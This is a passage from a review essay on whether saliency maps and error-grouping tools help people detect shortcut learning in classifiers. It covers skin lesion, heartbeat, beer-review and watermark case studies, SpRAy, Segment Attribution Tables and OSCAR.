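The wider conclusion, that the model deserved no trust even where the maps looked right, is harder to judge because the patches account for only part of the error. The test score was misleading, since Nauta and colleagues' original classifier correctly cleared 75.0% of all benign lesions but only 53.7% of those photographed without a patch. However, the retrained classifier, which was trained without any patches, cleared only 58.6% of the same patch-free lesions. It also cleared 99.3% of the patched ones after the patches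 had been painted over, so the photographs with patches seem to be easier for some other reason. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) suggests that the reason is their consistently smaller scale.

Repairing the model might have been an alternative to discarding it. Rieger and colleagues penalized the network during training whenever it gave importance to a patch. On test images without patches, this raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89, while leaving patched images out of the training data gave 0.88. Nauta and colleagues painted over the patches, which removed about half of the dangerous errors. Bissoto and colleagues tried to make networks unlearn all seven artefacts at once and concluded that the available methods were not ready. So a developer who took the dermatologist's complaint seriously could have improved the model, but would have had trouble showing that the problem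 was gone.

### One session without a comparison

In the session, the dermatologist went from a set of sorted heatmaps to a firm decision in half an hour, and gave a reason specific enough for someone else to check. Many explanations, by contrast, leave their users with only a vague impression.

The case study can't show that sorting the saliency maps led the dermatologist to discard the classifier. Boggust and colleagues argue that someone looking at randomly chosen images might not have noticed how often the model relied on the background. This is plausible, but no second dermatologist looked at unsorted maps for comparison. The researchers also chose the patterns that structured the conversation, and asking people how they feel about a model after each set of examples may encourage them to change their minds. Finally, the study recorded the dermatologist's attitude toward the model, but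 the dermatologist didn't diagnose anyone with or without its help.

A more serious gap is that the dermatologist saw only one model, and might also have rejected a good model with poor maps. Nauta and colleagues' two classifiers would be suitable for testing this. If the dermatologist saw sorted maps from both without knowing which was which, and trusted the retrained one more, that would be much better evidence that the maps led to justified trust.

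The interface also gave the dermatologist no way to follow up on a suspicion. The obvious next step was to remove the artefact from a photograph and see whether the prediction changed.

### Doctors who could edit the input

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh et al., 2021) introduces an interface that allowed this kind of test for a model that classified heartbeats. The model labelled the electrocardiogram trace of a single beat as normal or as one of three kinds of irregular beat. Its overall accuracy was 98.3%, but 89.3% of the beats were normal, and on two of the irregular kinds it was right only about 70% of the time.

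The participants were 11 physicians and three final-year medical students. They thought aloud while using three interfaces to classify beats, 12 with each interface, four of which the model had misclassified. The first interface gave the model's prediction and its probability, and used LIME to highlight the important parts of the trace. The second showed the 50 labeled training examples that the model treated as most similar to the beat. Users could overlay these traces to see how much they varied. The third also showed the similar examples, and added an editor that let users stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the beat and watch the result change.

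| Interface | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed with the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LIME highlights | 64% | 73% |
| Similar heartbeats | 70% | 48% |
| Similar heartbeats and editor | 67% | 50% |

With LIME, participants accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones. Seven began to give the correct answer, then saw the model's wrong one and persuaded themselves it was right. One physician thought a beat looked abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and then found features of the trace that seemed normal. Others couldn't tell which property of a highlighted section mattered, such as its height or width. The dermatologist had a similar difficulty with highlighted skin, but had the advantage of seeing many images with the same fault.

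Participants could compare similar examples with their own knowledge. In one case, most of the neighbours were normal beats, but a participant noticed that those contained a small wave missing from the beat in question. The participant rejected the model's answer and gave the correct one. All 14 participants said they gave the prediction less weight when the neighbouring traces varied a lot. When a prediction was wrong, they often said they would want more information about the patient first, rather than contradicting it outright.

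In a 2020 study of skin lesions, Bissoto and colleagues examined similar images after finding Grad-CAM's maps too coarse. The images closest to one with dark corners, by their network's measure, all had oval outlines, formed by dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the edge of a large lesion. A heatmap would have shown where the oval was in each image, but recognizing it as the common feature would still have required comparing the images.

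Ten of the 14 participants in the heartbeat study used the editor to test a specific idea. One suspected that the model had classified a beat as "ventricular" (an irregular beat that starts in the lower chambers of the heart) because the beat was narrow, and predicted that stretching it would change the result to normal. It did, and the participant became more confident in the model. Six participants made small changes to see whether the result was stable. One of them saw the result switch quickly from irregular to normal and began to doubt that the model could tell the two apart.

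The editor is a limited guide to whether to trust the model. The participant with the narrow beat believed that narrowness indicated a ventricular beat, but another said that ventricular beats should have a broad spike. If they meant the same part of the trace, one of them was mistaken, and the successful test may have strengthened a mistaken belief. The test could confirm how the model behaved, but the doctor still had to judge whether that behaviour made medical sense. Some students rarely used the editor because they didn't know enough to think of something to test.

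People accepted about as many wrong predictions with the editor as without it, so the figures don't show that editing helped them catch errors. The editor condition always came last, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result. The averages are also rough, because each person saw only four wrong predictions in each condition. The advantage of similar examples over LIME is large enough to take seriously, but the two interfaces differed in several ways, including whether they showed a probability.

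Participants were also confused when the similar examples didn't look similar. Suresh and colleagues think this was partly due to a shortage of training data, since only 2.7% of the training beats belonged to one of the irregular classes. The participants didn't think of this explanation during the study, but they understood it when the researchers told them afterwards.

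## A researcher finds what an unsorted reading of beer reviews had missed

Boggust and colleagues also tried Shared Interest with a machine-learning researcher who, unlike the dermatologist, already knew the model. The researcher had helped develop Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), a method that finds small parts of an input sufficient for a model to reach the same decision. While developing SIS, the team had applied it to a network that predicts ratings from beer reviews and compared the words SIS selected with the sentences people had marked as relevant. In a 45-minute session, the researcher looked at this material again, this time sorted by Shared Interest.

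### The reviews and their annotations

The reviews come from BeerAdvocate, a website where users describe a beer and rate its appearance, smell, taste and feel. Carter and colleagues trained a separate network for each aspect they studied. The session used the appearance network, which was trained on 80,000 reviews to predict a rating between 0 and 1. Its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the real ratings on 7,000 test reviews, but at only 0.56 on the 994 reviews with annotated sentences.

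The annotations are older than the network. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, first paid crowd workers to say which aspect each of 9,245 sentences discussed. The workers agreed with McAuley's own labels only about 30% of the time, when random answers would have agreed 20% of the time. The team then hired two people who knew about beer, and both labelled the same 1,000 reviews. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93. The formula is

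κ = (P − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

where P is the share of sentences on which two annotators agree and K is the number of possible labels. Random labelling gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. With five labels, a kappa of 0.93 means that the experts agreed on about 94% of the sentences, which leaves roughly 500 on which they differed.

They also gave each sentence only one label, so if a sentence described both colour and smell, the annotation would miss one. *EDUCE* (2019), which used the same annotations, describes them as having one or several labels, so the released version may be more complete than the 2012 account suggests.

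Boggust and colleagues write that SIS selected words using an 85% confidence threshold, but this network outputs only a predicted rating, with no measure of confidence. In Carter and colleagues' analysis, the threshold applies to that rating, which must be at least 0.85 for a favourable review and at most 0.45 for an unfavourable one. Reviews with predicted ratings between 0.45 and 0.85 have no subset, so the method can't show how the network handles lukewarm reviews.

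### Forty-five minutes with the sorted reviews

The researcher's confidence in SIS rose at first. Most reviews had high saliency coverage (SC), meaning nearly all the selected words were in the annotated sentences. Some subsets contained words specific to appearance, such as "red", "copper" and "head", and left out uninformative words like "the".

This was weaker evidence than it seemed. The team had computed an equivalent of SC in its original analysis, so the researcher was largely seeing a familiar result. High SC is also evidence of alignment rather than faithfulness. A better reason to trust SIS is that it tests each subset on the network, although this doesn't show that the network didn't use the rest of the review.

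The researcher's confidence in the network fell. Among the "sufficient subset" reviews, where the prediction was right and the selected words covered only a small part of the annotation, "beautiful" alone was sometimes enough for a high rating. The researcher thought it natural for such words to go with a good appearance, but didn't think they should be enough to separate appearance from the other aspects. The researcher was more worried by another group of reviews, in which the network had relied on general praise and got the rating wrong.

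Boggust and colleagues call this second group "insufficient context", a name that isn't in their list of eight patterns. By analogy with "sufficient context", it should mean a wrong prediction with low overlap, which they list as a "distractor". It could also be a slip for "insufficient subset". The difference matters because a distractor would mean the network had based its favorable prediction on a sentence about something else, while an insufficient subset would mean it had used the right sentence but still predicted wrongly.

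The network may have learnt to rely on praise because a beer that scores well on one aspect tends to score well on the others. McAuley and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.64 between the ratings on BeerAdvocate. When they trained a simple word-based model, "skunky" became one of the strongest predictors of a one-star rating for every aspect, although it describes only smell. But Carter and colleagues used a version of the data with decorrelated ratings, which should have weakened this shortcut. "Beautiful" is also much better evidence of a beer's appearance than "skunky" is. Boggust and colleagues don't report trying the obvious test, a review that calls the smell beautiful and the colour dull.

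During the session, the researcher also found incomplete or incorrect annotations, and said that the original analysis had not turned up any. They were in the "sufficient context" reviews, where the prediction was right but the selected words lay outside the annotated sentences. Low overlap can also occur when the annotation is right and the network uses the wrong part of the review. In one example, the aroma network selected the word "zilch" from a remark about taste. Anyone who reads the sentence can tell the two cases apart, whereas the dermatologist couldn't tell what a highlighted patch of skin meant.

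### A second look at familiar work

The discovery about the annotations is the session's strongest result because anyone with the reviews can check it. Boggust and colleagues don't say how many annotations were wrong, but the experts disagreed over roughly 500 sentences, so some errors are likely.

The finding about "beautiful" was less new. Carter and colleagues had already grouped similar subsets from the 7,000 test reviews and listed the most common ones in a supplement. For favourable predictions about appearance, the most common subset was the single word "beautiful", with 376 occurrences, compared with 83 for "gorgeous". They had also criticised a second network, trained on aroma, for relying on words of general praise. The researcher remembered seeing this kind of fault before, but said that Shared Interest had made particular words like "beautiful" stand out sooner.

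The evidence that sorting helped is weak. The only participant compared the session with a memory of earlier work, and a second look at familiar data might reveal something new in any order. The researcher also had a stake in SIS and came from the same MIT laboratory as some of the people who built Shared Interest. The faults the researcher reported were in the network and the annotations, and finding them reflects well on SIS, so the reports do little to ease concerns about bias. The researcher's belief that Shared Interest would have led to more discoveries the first time is only a guess.

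### Why a reader can miss a recurring fault

In the original analysis, the researcher had "skimmed through a big file" of unsorted reviews and found it hard to keep track of the patterns. Others read only a sample. One practitioner told Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (*ExCritique*, 2026), "We usually sample examples, which is not very satisfactory."

If a fault affects a share p of the cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include no example of it is (1 − p)^n. The 376 occurrences of "beautiful" in 7,000 reviews suggest a p of about 5%, or slightly less if some reviews count twice. Someone who read 20 reviews would then have a 0.95^20 ≈ 36% chance of seeing no example.

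One example is rarely enough to recognise a pattern. If a reader needs three, the chance of missing the fault is the chance of seeing none, one or two:

| Share of cases with the fault | Chance of no example in 20 | Chance of fewer than three in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 36% | 92% |
| 10% | 12% | 68% |
| 20% | 1% | 21% |

A reader would need a sample of 59 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of cases, and a sample of 124 to have the same chance of seeing at least three. These figures assume the reader notices the fault every time, which is optimistic. A ruler beside a lesion is easy to spot on a heatmap, but a reader can miss the word "beautiful" because it looks reasonable in a favourable description of a beer.

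A run of good saliency maps can also mislead, because many inputs don't contain the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives this as a reason individual heatmaps can't show that a model consistently avoids a shortcut.

Sampling probably doesn't fully explain what the researcher missed, since a big file would have contained many examples. At 5%, though, they would have been about 20 reviews apart, and the researcher might have dismissed each one before reaching the next. A more disciplined reader can compensate by going back. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), the researchers read all 900 records of three language models doing tasks. They noted each pattern, watched for it to recur, and checked earlier models for patterns they noticed in later ones. This is thorough, but it takes a lot of reading,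 since a single record typically ran to tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words).

### What sorting changes

Sorting helps by making a fault more common among the reviews someone reads. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reviews have the same fault, and a filter picks out 100 reviews that include 40 of those 50. The fault's rate rises from 5% to 40%, and the chance of seeing fewer than three examples in 20 reviews falls from 92% to about 0.4%. The reader can also go through all 100 and count how often the fault occurs.

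Sorting works only if the score is related to the fault. Shared Interest measures where the selected words are, so it can't separate good evidence from bad inside the annotated region. If a 12-word sentence about appearance contains both "copper" and "beautiful", selecting either word alone gives an SC of 1 and a ground truth coverage (GTC) of 0.08. Both cases fall in the "sufficient subset" group, and the researcher had to read the words to see which was the worse reason for a high rating. A list of the most common subsets, like the one in Carter and colleagues' supplement, is better for finding this kind of fault and needs no annotations. But it wouldn't have revealed the wrong annotations, because that requires comparing the selected words with the annotated sentences.

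### Controlled comparisons

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether grouping a model's errors helps people understand them. The model was a network that detected objects in photographs. The researchers showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images and asked them to describe a kind of photograph on which the network did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. Two programs, PlaneSpot and Domino, had produced some of the sets by grouping similar images with many errors. The other sets were random samples of the network's errors. The researchers then measured the network's accuracy on a further sample of images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object.

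| Images shown | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| Grouped by PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Grouped by Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The experiment is better evidence than the beer-review session because the researchers checked people's beliefs against the network's behaviour. However, everyone started from images the network had got wrong or from groups with many errors, so the experiment provides little evidence about correct predictions made for bad reasons.

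The groups could also mislead people. A description that fitted more of the images in a group was no more likely to be correct. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the programs favour errors, so a group can consist of the few failures from a category that the network usually handles well. Participants also disagreed about what the groups showed, and all three people who saw a group gave the same description for only a quarter of those the programs had made.

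A list of "beautiful" subsets has a similar weakness. It includes only reviews in which the word was enough for the network to predict a high rating, and leaves out those that contain the word but got a low predicted rating. Searching for every review that contains "beautiful" would show how much the network depends on it.

A tool called AdaVision lets people make this kind of check as they go. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), 40 participants typed in a kind of scene, looked at matching photographs and marked the ones the model got wrong. AdaVision then retrieved photographs similar to the failures, and a language model suggested other scenes to try. With these features, participants found nearly twice as many failures as with a plain image search. Twelve participants found two or more distinct faults, compared with one participant in the plain-search round. The study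 doesn't show how much AdaVision improves on reading through examples, because it compared the tool with image search.

The same paper tested a strong image classifier on new photographs. The classifier failed on 28% of those from scenes that people had refined with AdaVision, and on less than 9% of those from groups that Domino had found and another program had described. Domino did well in Johnson and colleagues' study, but there people wrote the descriptions and the network was weaker, which may explain the difference. Together, the two results suggest that automatic grouping is most useful when a person interprets the groups and tests the interpretation on new examples.

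Hossain and colleagues built a more recent tool for inspecting the explanations an AI model writes for its answers about images. Sixteen researchers and practitioners, mostly PhD students, spent ten minutes with the tool and ten with a spreadsheet-style display. They found an average of 2.44 possible problems with the tool and 1.69 with the spreadsheet. The difference was barely statistically significant, and nobody checked whether the problems were real. The spreadsheet could already sort examples by score, so the experiment measured what filters and a map of similar examples add to sorting. Participants' trust in the automatic scores did not differ significantly between the tool and the spreadsheet.

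Other evaluations relied on opinion. *CLEAR* (2025) used a questionnaire to ask 12 users how an error-analysis tool compared with their current approach, and *HiBug2* (2025) asked four practitioners which of two tools they preferred. Neither evaluation can show whether people find more real faults with the tools than by reading unsorted examples.

The other text tool shows that a new display can also draw attention away from some faults. In *Evalet* (2025), ten participants reviewed horror stories and advertisements written by one language model, along with another model's evaluations of them. One version of the interface broke each text into short passages and grouped those that served a similar purpose. The other kept the texts whole and grouped them by a summary of the evaluation. Participants found an average of 3.40 faults in the evaluations with the passages, compared with 2.30 with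 the whole texts. But they found fewer faults in the texts themselves (2.70 compared with 3.60), although this difference could be due to chance. With the passages, they opened fewer complete texts and said they tended to lose sight of structure and coherence.

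## Finding a photographer's watermark by grouping saliency maps

Shared Interest can sort saliency maps only when people have annotated the inputs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, instead grouped maps by similarity, which needs no annotations. In the paper's best-known case, an image classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark in the corner of the picture. Later researchers often cite this case as evidence that saliency maps can expose a shortcut. But Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, reported that maps can highlight a watermark almost as strongly when it doesn't help the model tell the classes apart as when it does.

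### A tag in the corner of the picture

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images that researchers had long used to compare classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two models that recognised its 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the visual texture of many small patches and passes the summary to a linear model. The other was a neural network already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The two were about equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%.

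The researchers drew the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output score among the pixels. It starts from the score and works backwards, one layer at a time. Each unit passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j,

where R_j is the relevance of unit j and z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j. The pixel scores therefore add up to the original output, unlike those in a vanilla gradient map.

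For some pictures, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag gave the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, because they came from the same online collection, and apparently nobody had noticed.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by removing and adding the tag. When they edited it out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". They show these edits on individual photographs and don't report how often the edits worked across the collection. They also compared unedited test pictures, and the classifier recognised considerably more of the horses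 in pictures with the tag than in pictures without it.

They concluded that the classifier would probably fail to detect horses in the real world. The tag alone wouldn't justify that conclusion, because only a fifth of the horse pictures had it. But many of the others came from jumping tournaments, and the maps suggested that the classifier was using the hurdles.

### How the grouping works

The team first found the tag by reading maps one at a time. Their grouping method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), then separated the tagged pictures from the rest. SpRAy computes an LRP map for every picture of one class and shrinks each map to the same small grid, here 20 by 20 cells. It then links each map to the few others most similar to it, forming a network.

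To find groups in this network, the method uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. The entry w_ij of W is 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and D is a diagonal matrix that records how many links each map has. If f assigns a number f_i to each map, then

fᵀLf = Σ (f_i − f_j)², summed over all linked pairs.

This sum is zero only if each map has the same number as the maps it is linked to. If the maps fall into two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, and L has two zero eigenvalues. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups.

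Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the method looks for eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump. Suppose six maps form two groups of three, and each map is linked to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the groups changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which works in the same way. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a group, and a person looks at the groups.

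The method found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's saliency maps for horses. One highlighted the horse and rider, another the hurdles, and two the tag. The tag had two groups because it appeared in a different place in portrait and landscape pictures. Grouping the photographs themselves put similar scenes together but didn't isolate the tag, which covers only a few pixels.

The eigenvalues can also help an analyst choose which classes to inspect. When the researchers ranked the 20 classes by second-smallest eigenvalue, "horse" came first and "boat" second for the Fisher vector classifier. The saliency maps for "boat" highlighted the water, and the classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

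SpRAy needs a person to recognise what a group has in common and decide whether it is a shortcut, although Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the method summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". It can also miss a strategy that doesn't divide the pictures into clear groups. For example, the eigenvalues gave little sign that the Fisher vector classifier relied on plain sky to recognise aeroplanes.

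Later work repeated and extended the method. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* applied it to handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, and found one group of maps for colour and another for shape. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted it to larger collections by using the eigenvectors to plot the maps in two dimensions, so that people could look for clusters by eye.

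### The padding around the aeroplanes

The team already knew about the horse tag, so finding it with SpRAy doesn't show that grouping finds more than manual review. A flaw in the neural network is better evidence. The network required square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels along its edge, which often added strips of plain blue to photographs of aeroplanes in flight. They had read maps from all 20 classes without noticing a problem, but SpRAy separated a small group of aeroplane maps that highlighted the strips.

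To check this finding, they made the pictures square in other ways, such as cropping them or filling the strips with random noise. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, and noise lowered it most. In pictures without aeroplanes, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the score. The network therefore used the padding, but didn't depend mainly on it.

This directly compares reading maps with grouping them, although the same team did both and doesn't say how carefully it read the maps the first time. No outside practitioners took part, so the paper provides no evidence about how the groups would affect anyone's trust.

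### The same watermark in three training sets

The horse map alone does not show that the model relied on the tag. A tag has sharp edges and often contrasts with its background, so a saliency method might highlight it either way. Clark and colleagues tested this with three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In one version, a translucent logo with lettering appeared near the top of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In another, this watermark appeared on half of each, and in the third it was absent.

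They trained 25 small neural networks on each version and tested each network on all three. The table gives the average AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the skin lesion experiments.

| Watermark in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: 50% of each | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

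The networks in the top row had learnt the shortcut. They did best while the watermark still predicted the class, and their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer did. The networks in the middle row did equally well on every test.

Clark and colleagues then mapped each test picture with and without the watermark, using deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. They scored each map by dividing the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average importance of all pixels. The area scored about 1 without the watermark and, for all three kinds of network, about 2 with it. Since the watermark covered 12% of the picture, a score of 2 means it received about a quarter of the total importance.

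R² measures how much of the variation in these scores a given factor explains. The middle column below covers all three kinds of network, and the last covers only those trained on images containing the watermark.

| Saliency method | Watermark present in the test picture | Watermark tied to the class in training, or not |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.02 |
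| Gradient SHAP | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| LRP-ε | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| LRP-αβ | 0.54 | 0.03 |

The figures in the last column are low partly because the analysis pooled pictures with and without the watermark. For LRP-ε, the watermark's presence explained 70% of the variation between these two kinds of network, so its role in training explained about a tenth of the remaining 30%, which is still too little for anyone to judge that role from a single map.

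The watermark's importance was highest in the networks trained without it. Even a simple edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced a similar pattern. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is.

They found further support by storing the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones. Networks trained on these files performed about as well as the earlier ones. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark lowered the importance of that area instead of raising it. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark. So an arbitrary choice about how to store brightness can affect whether a user sees the watermark highlighted.

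A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. When brightness stopped predicting the class, the AUROC of networks that had learnt to use it fell from 0.97 to 0.64. However, every saliency method except deconvolution assigned brightness more importance in bright pictures than in dark ones, whatever the network had learnt.

### Why a highlighted watermark can lead to the wrong decision

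A highlighted watermark should make someone suspicious only if it is more common in maps of faulty models than in maps of sound ones. Suppose that one classifier in five is faulty because it relies on the watermark, and that maps highlight the watermark 95% of the time for faulty and sound classifiers alike. The chance that a classifier with a highlighted watermark is faulty is then still one in five. A developer who rejected every classifier with such a map would discard four sound ones for each faulty one. If sound classifiers produced such maps only 30% of the time, the chance would rise to 44%. These rates are illustrative, but experiments with planted hospital tags have measured false alarms of this kind.

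In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the networks trained with the watermark on half of each class had nothing wrong with them, but a user who saw their maps could easily reject the networks. The maps might have been faithful, because a network can use the watermark to work out what the picture looks like underneath and so cancel the watermark's effect. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" such a network could make it worse. Cancelling can't explain the maps of the networks that never saw the watermark in training, because they had no chance to learn to do it.

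The maps might also lead someone to trust a faulty model if they reviewed only pictures without the watermark. In those pictures, the maps gave the area where the watermark would appear only average importance, even for networks that had learnt the shortcut. Those networks could still use its absence as evidence of a cat.

The coloured patches beside some skin lesions are also conspicuous, so a map that highlights one is weaker evidence against a melanoma classifier than it seems. But the dermatologist saw LIME maps, which Clark and colleagues didn't test. LIME may be less prone to this error because it runs the model on altered pictures.

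### Objections to the test

One weakness is that Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every pixel's score, which treats evidence for "dog" and evidence against it as equally important. The watermark should usually raise the score for "dog" in a network that had learnt the shortcut, but not in a sound network. A map that kept the signs might therefore distinguish the two networks. The researchers wanted to measure importance for either class, so their results don't show whether it would.

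They also used each method's default settings and only one general type of network. They defend the defaults as common practice, and point out that tuning a method to highlight the right object requires annotations and would make it less useful for finding something unexpected. These arguments are reasonable, but other settings or networks might still give better results.

The strength of the shortcut may matter too. *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes a test in which every training picture of a car had a small white square in the corner and no picture of a cat did. On test pictures with the square, the brightest point of the map fell inside it 96% of the time with vanilla gradients and 100% with Grad-CAM. This seldom happened with a network trained without the square. The square predicted the class perfectly, whereas Clark and colleagues' watermark was on a fifth of the cats, so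 maps may reveal strong reliance better than moderate reliance.

The horse case is also harder to dismiss than Clark and colleagues suggest. Both of the 2019 models received the same tagged photograph, but only the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the tag. If the tag's conspicuousness were the whole explanation, the neural network's map should have highlighted it too. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models had different designs and the researchers used different versions of LRP for them. The edits to the photographs are much stronger evidence because they don't depend on the map.

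### Confirming a suspicion by changing the picture

A practitioner who sees a highlighted watermark can test whether the model relies on it by removing it from many pictures and adding it to others. If removing it barely changes the predictions, there is little reason to reject the model. The suspicion is well founded if the model misses the class that usually carries the watermark once it is removed, and predicts that class when it is added to other pictures.

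A test that adds a watermark but never removes one can mislead. Networks trained without Clark and colleagues' watermark couldn't have learnt it as a shortcut, but their AUROC still fell from 0.90 on unmarked pictures to 0.85 when most of the dog pictures had it. That was lower than when half of each class had it, which suggests that the watermark pushed predictions towards "cat". An unfamiliar object can therefore change a prediction simply because the model wasn't trained on it.

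Removing a suspected shortcut can also have side effects. In *Seeing Why* (2026), saliency maps of an experimental image classifier highlighted the top edge of leopard pictures, which had a dark row of pixels. When the researchers replaced the border of every picture with that picture's average brightness, accuracy on leopards fell to 10%. This supports the suspicion that the classifier used the dark row to recognize leopards, but overall accuracy also fell, from 62% to 47%. Only four of the 100 validation pictures showed leopards. If leopards were similarly rare in the test set, most of the overall loss must have come from other classes, so replacing the borders did more than remove the leopard shortcut. Comparing the loss for each class would show how much of it was specific to leopards.

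### Segment Attribution Tables

Summarising many maps doesn't necessarily remove the error. Clark and colleagues also extracted the main pattern of variation from the maps of 1,440 marked test pictures, and it clearly showed the watermark for every method and all three kinds of network. Grouping or averaging such maps could therefore make a model seem to rely consistently on a harmless watermark.

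Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, summarise maps by the names of the things in the picture. They argue that SpRAy depends too much on position and would split a watermark that moves around into several groups, as it did with the horse tag. In their method, a second model divides each picture into named segments, such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark". The average importance of segment i is

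ā_i = (1/Z_i) Σ A_xy, summed over the pixels in the segment,

where A_xy is the saliency score of a pixel and Z_i is the number of pixels in the segment. The method takes the absolute value after averaging, so positive and negative scores within a segment can cancel out. It then ranks the segments within each picture and combines the results for each name across the dataset. The result is a Segment Attribution Table.

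To test the tables, Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark on a varying share of the zebra training pictures. They put the watermark on every test picture when they drew the saliency maps. The watermark began to rank highly in the tables once about 15% of the training zebras had it. Accuracy with and without the watermark stayed similar until the share passed 25%, so the tables revealed the problem at a lower share than accuracy did.

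This is some evidence that the maps responded to training, because the test pictures stayed the same. But Hinns and Martens never put the watermark on horses and zebras equally often, so the experiment doesn't show whether a harmless watermark would also rank highly. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar rise for a planted patch as it became more common in training, but that patch was also tied to one class. Keeping the signs until after averaging may help, but taking the absolute value at the end still hides whether the watermark counted for or against a class.

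A table can list a watermark only if the second model marks it as a segment, and in this experiment the researchers had set that model to look for one. A table on its own therefore doesn't guard against rejecting a sound model. Comparing tables from two models is more informative. Hinns and Martens compared a network trained on actions in typical settings, such as climbing on rock, with a second network trained on more varied pictures. The person was more important, and the scenery generally less important, for the second network. The scenery was conspicuous for both, so conspicuousness can't easily explain the difference.

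### OSCAR

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) builds such a comparison into a method called OSCAR, which checks whether a model relies on cues linked to a particular attribute, such as a person's sex. OSCAR uses three models: the one under review, one trained to predict the attribute, and a baseline trained for the original task on data in which the attribute is roughly balanced.

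OSCAR divides every map into regions, ranks them by importance within each picture, and takes each region's median rank across the dataset. This gives one list of ranks per model. It then uses the baseline's ranks to predict those of the other two models and keeps what is left over, called the residuals. If e_T and e_A are the residuals for the reviewed model and the attribute predictor, the main score is

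ρ = corr(e_T, e_A).

A high score means that the reviewed model emphasises the same regions as the attribute predictor more than the baseline does. A feature that every model's map highlights will also rank highly for the baseline, so this comparison should remove much of the effect of a feature simply being conspicuous.

In one experiment, nearly all the blond people in the training photographs were women and nearly all the others were men. The score for a network that predicted hair colour was 0.96. The score fell and eventually became negative as Achara and colleagues added more blond men and dark-haired women. In a similar experiment with chest X-rays, the score fell towards zero. Unlike the horse and zebra test, these experiments show that the score changes with how closely the attribute is tied to the class.

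They also used the result to change the hair-colour network's behaviour, reducing the influence of the suspect regions and increasing that of the regions linked to hair. This raised accuracy for the group the network handled worst from 21% to 75%. Shifting the same weights to other places left the average at 21%. On chest X-rays, the same procedure slightly improved one network and made another slightly worse.

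OSCAR therefore protects better against Clark and colleagues' error than Segment Attribution Tables do, but neither study tested it on watermarks. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, a network trained without the watermark gave it more importance than one trained on data where it appeared equally often in both classes. If the first network were the reviewed model and the second were the baseline, OSCAR might still wrongly indicate that the reviewed model relies on the watermark. The score also ignores the size of the residuals, so a small but consistent difference can produce a high correlation.

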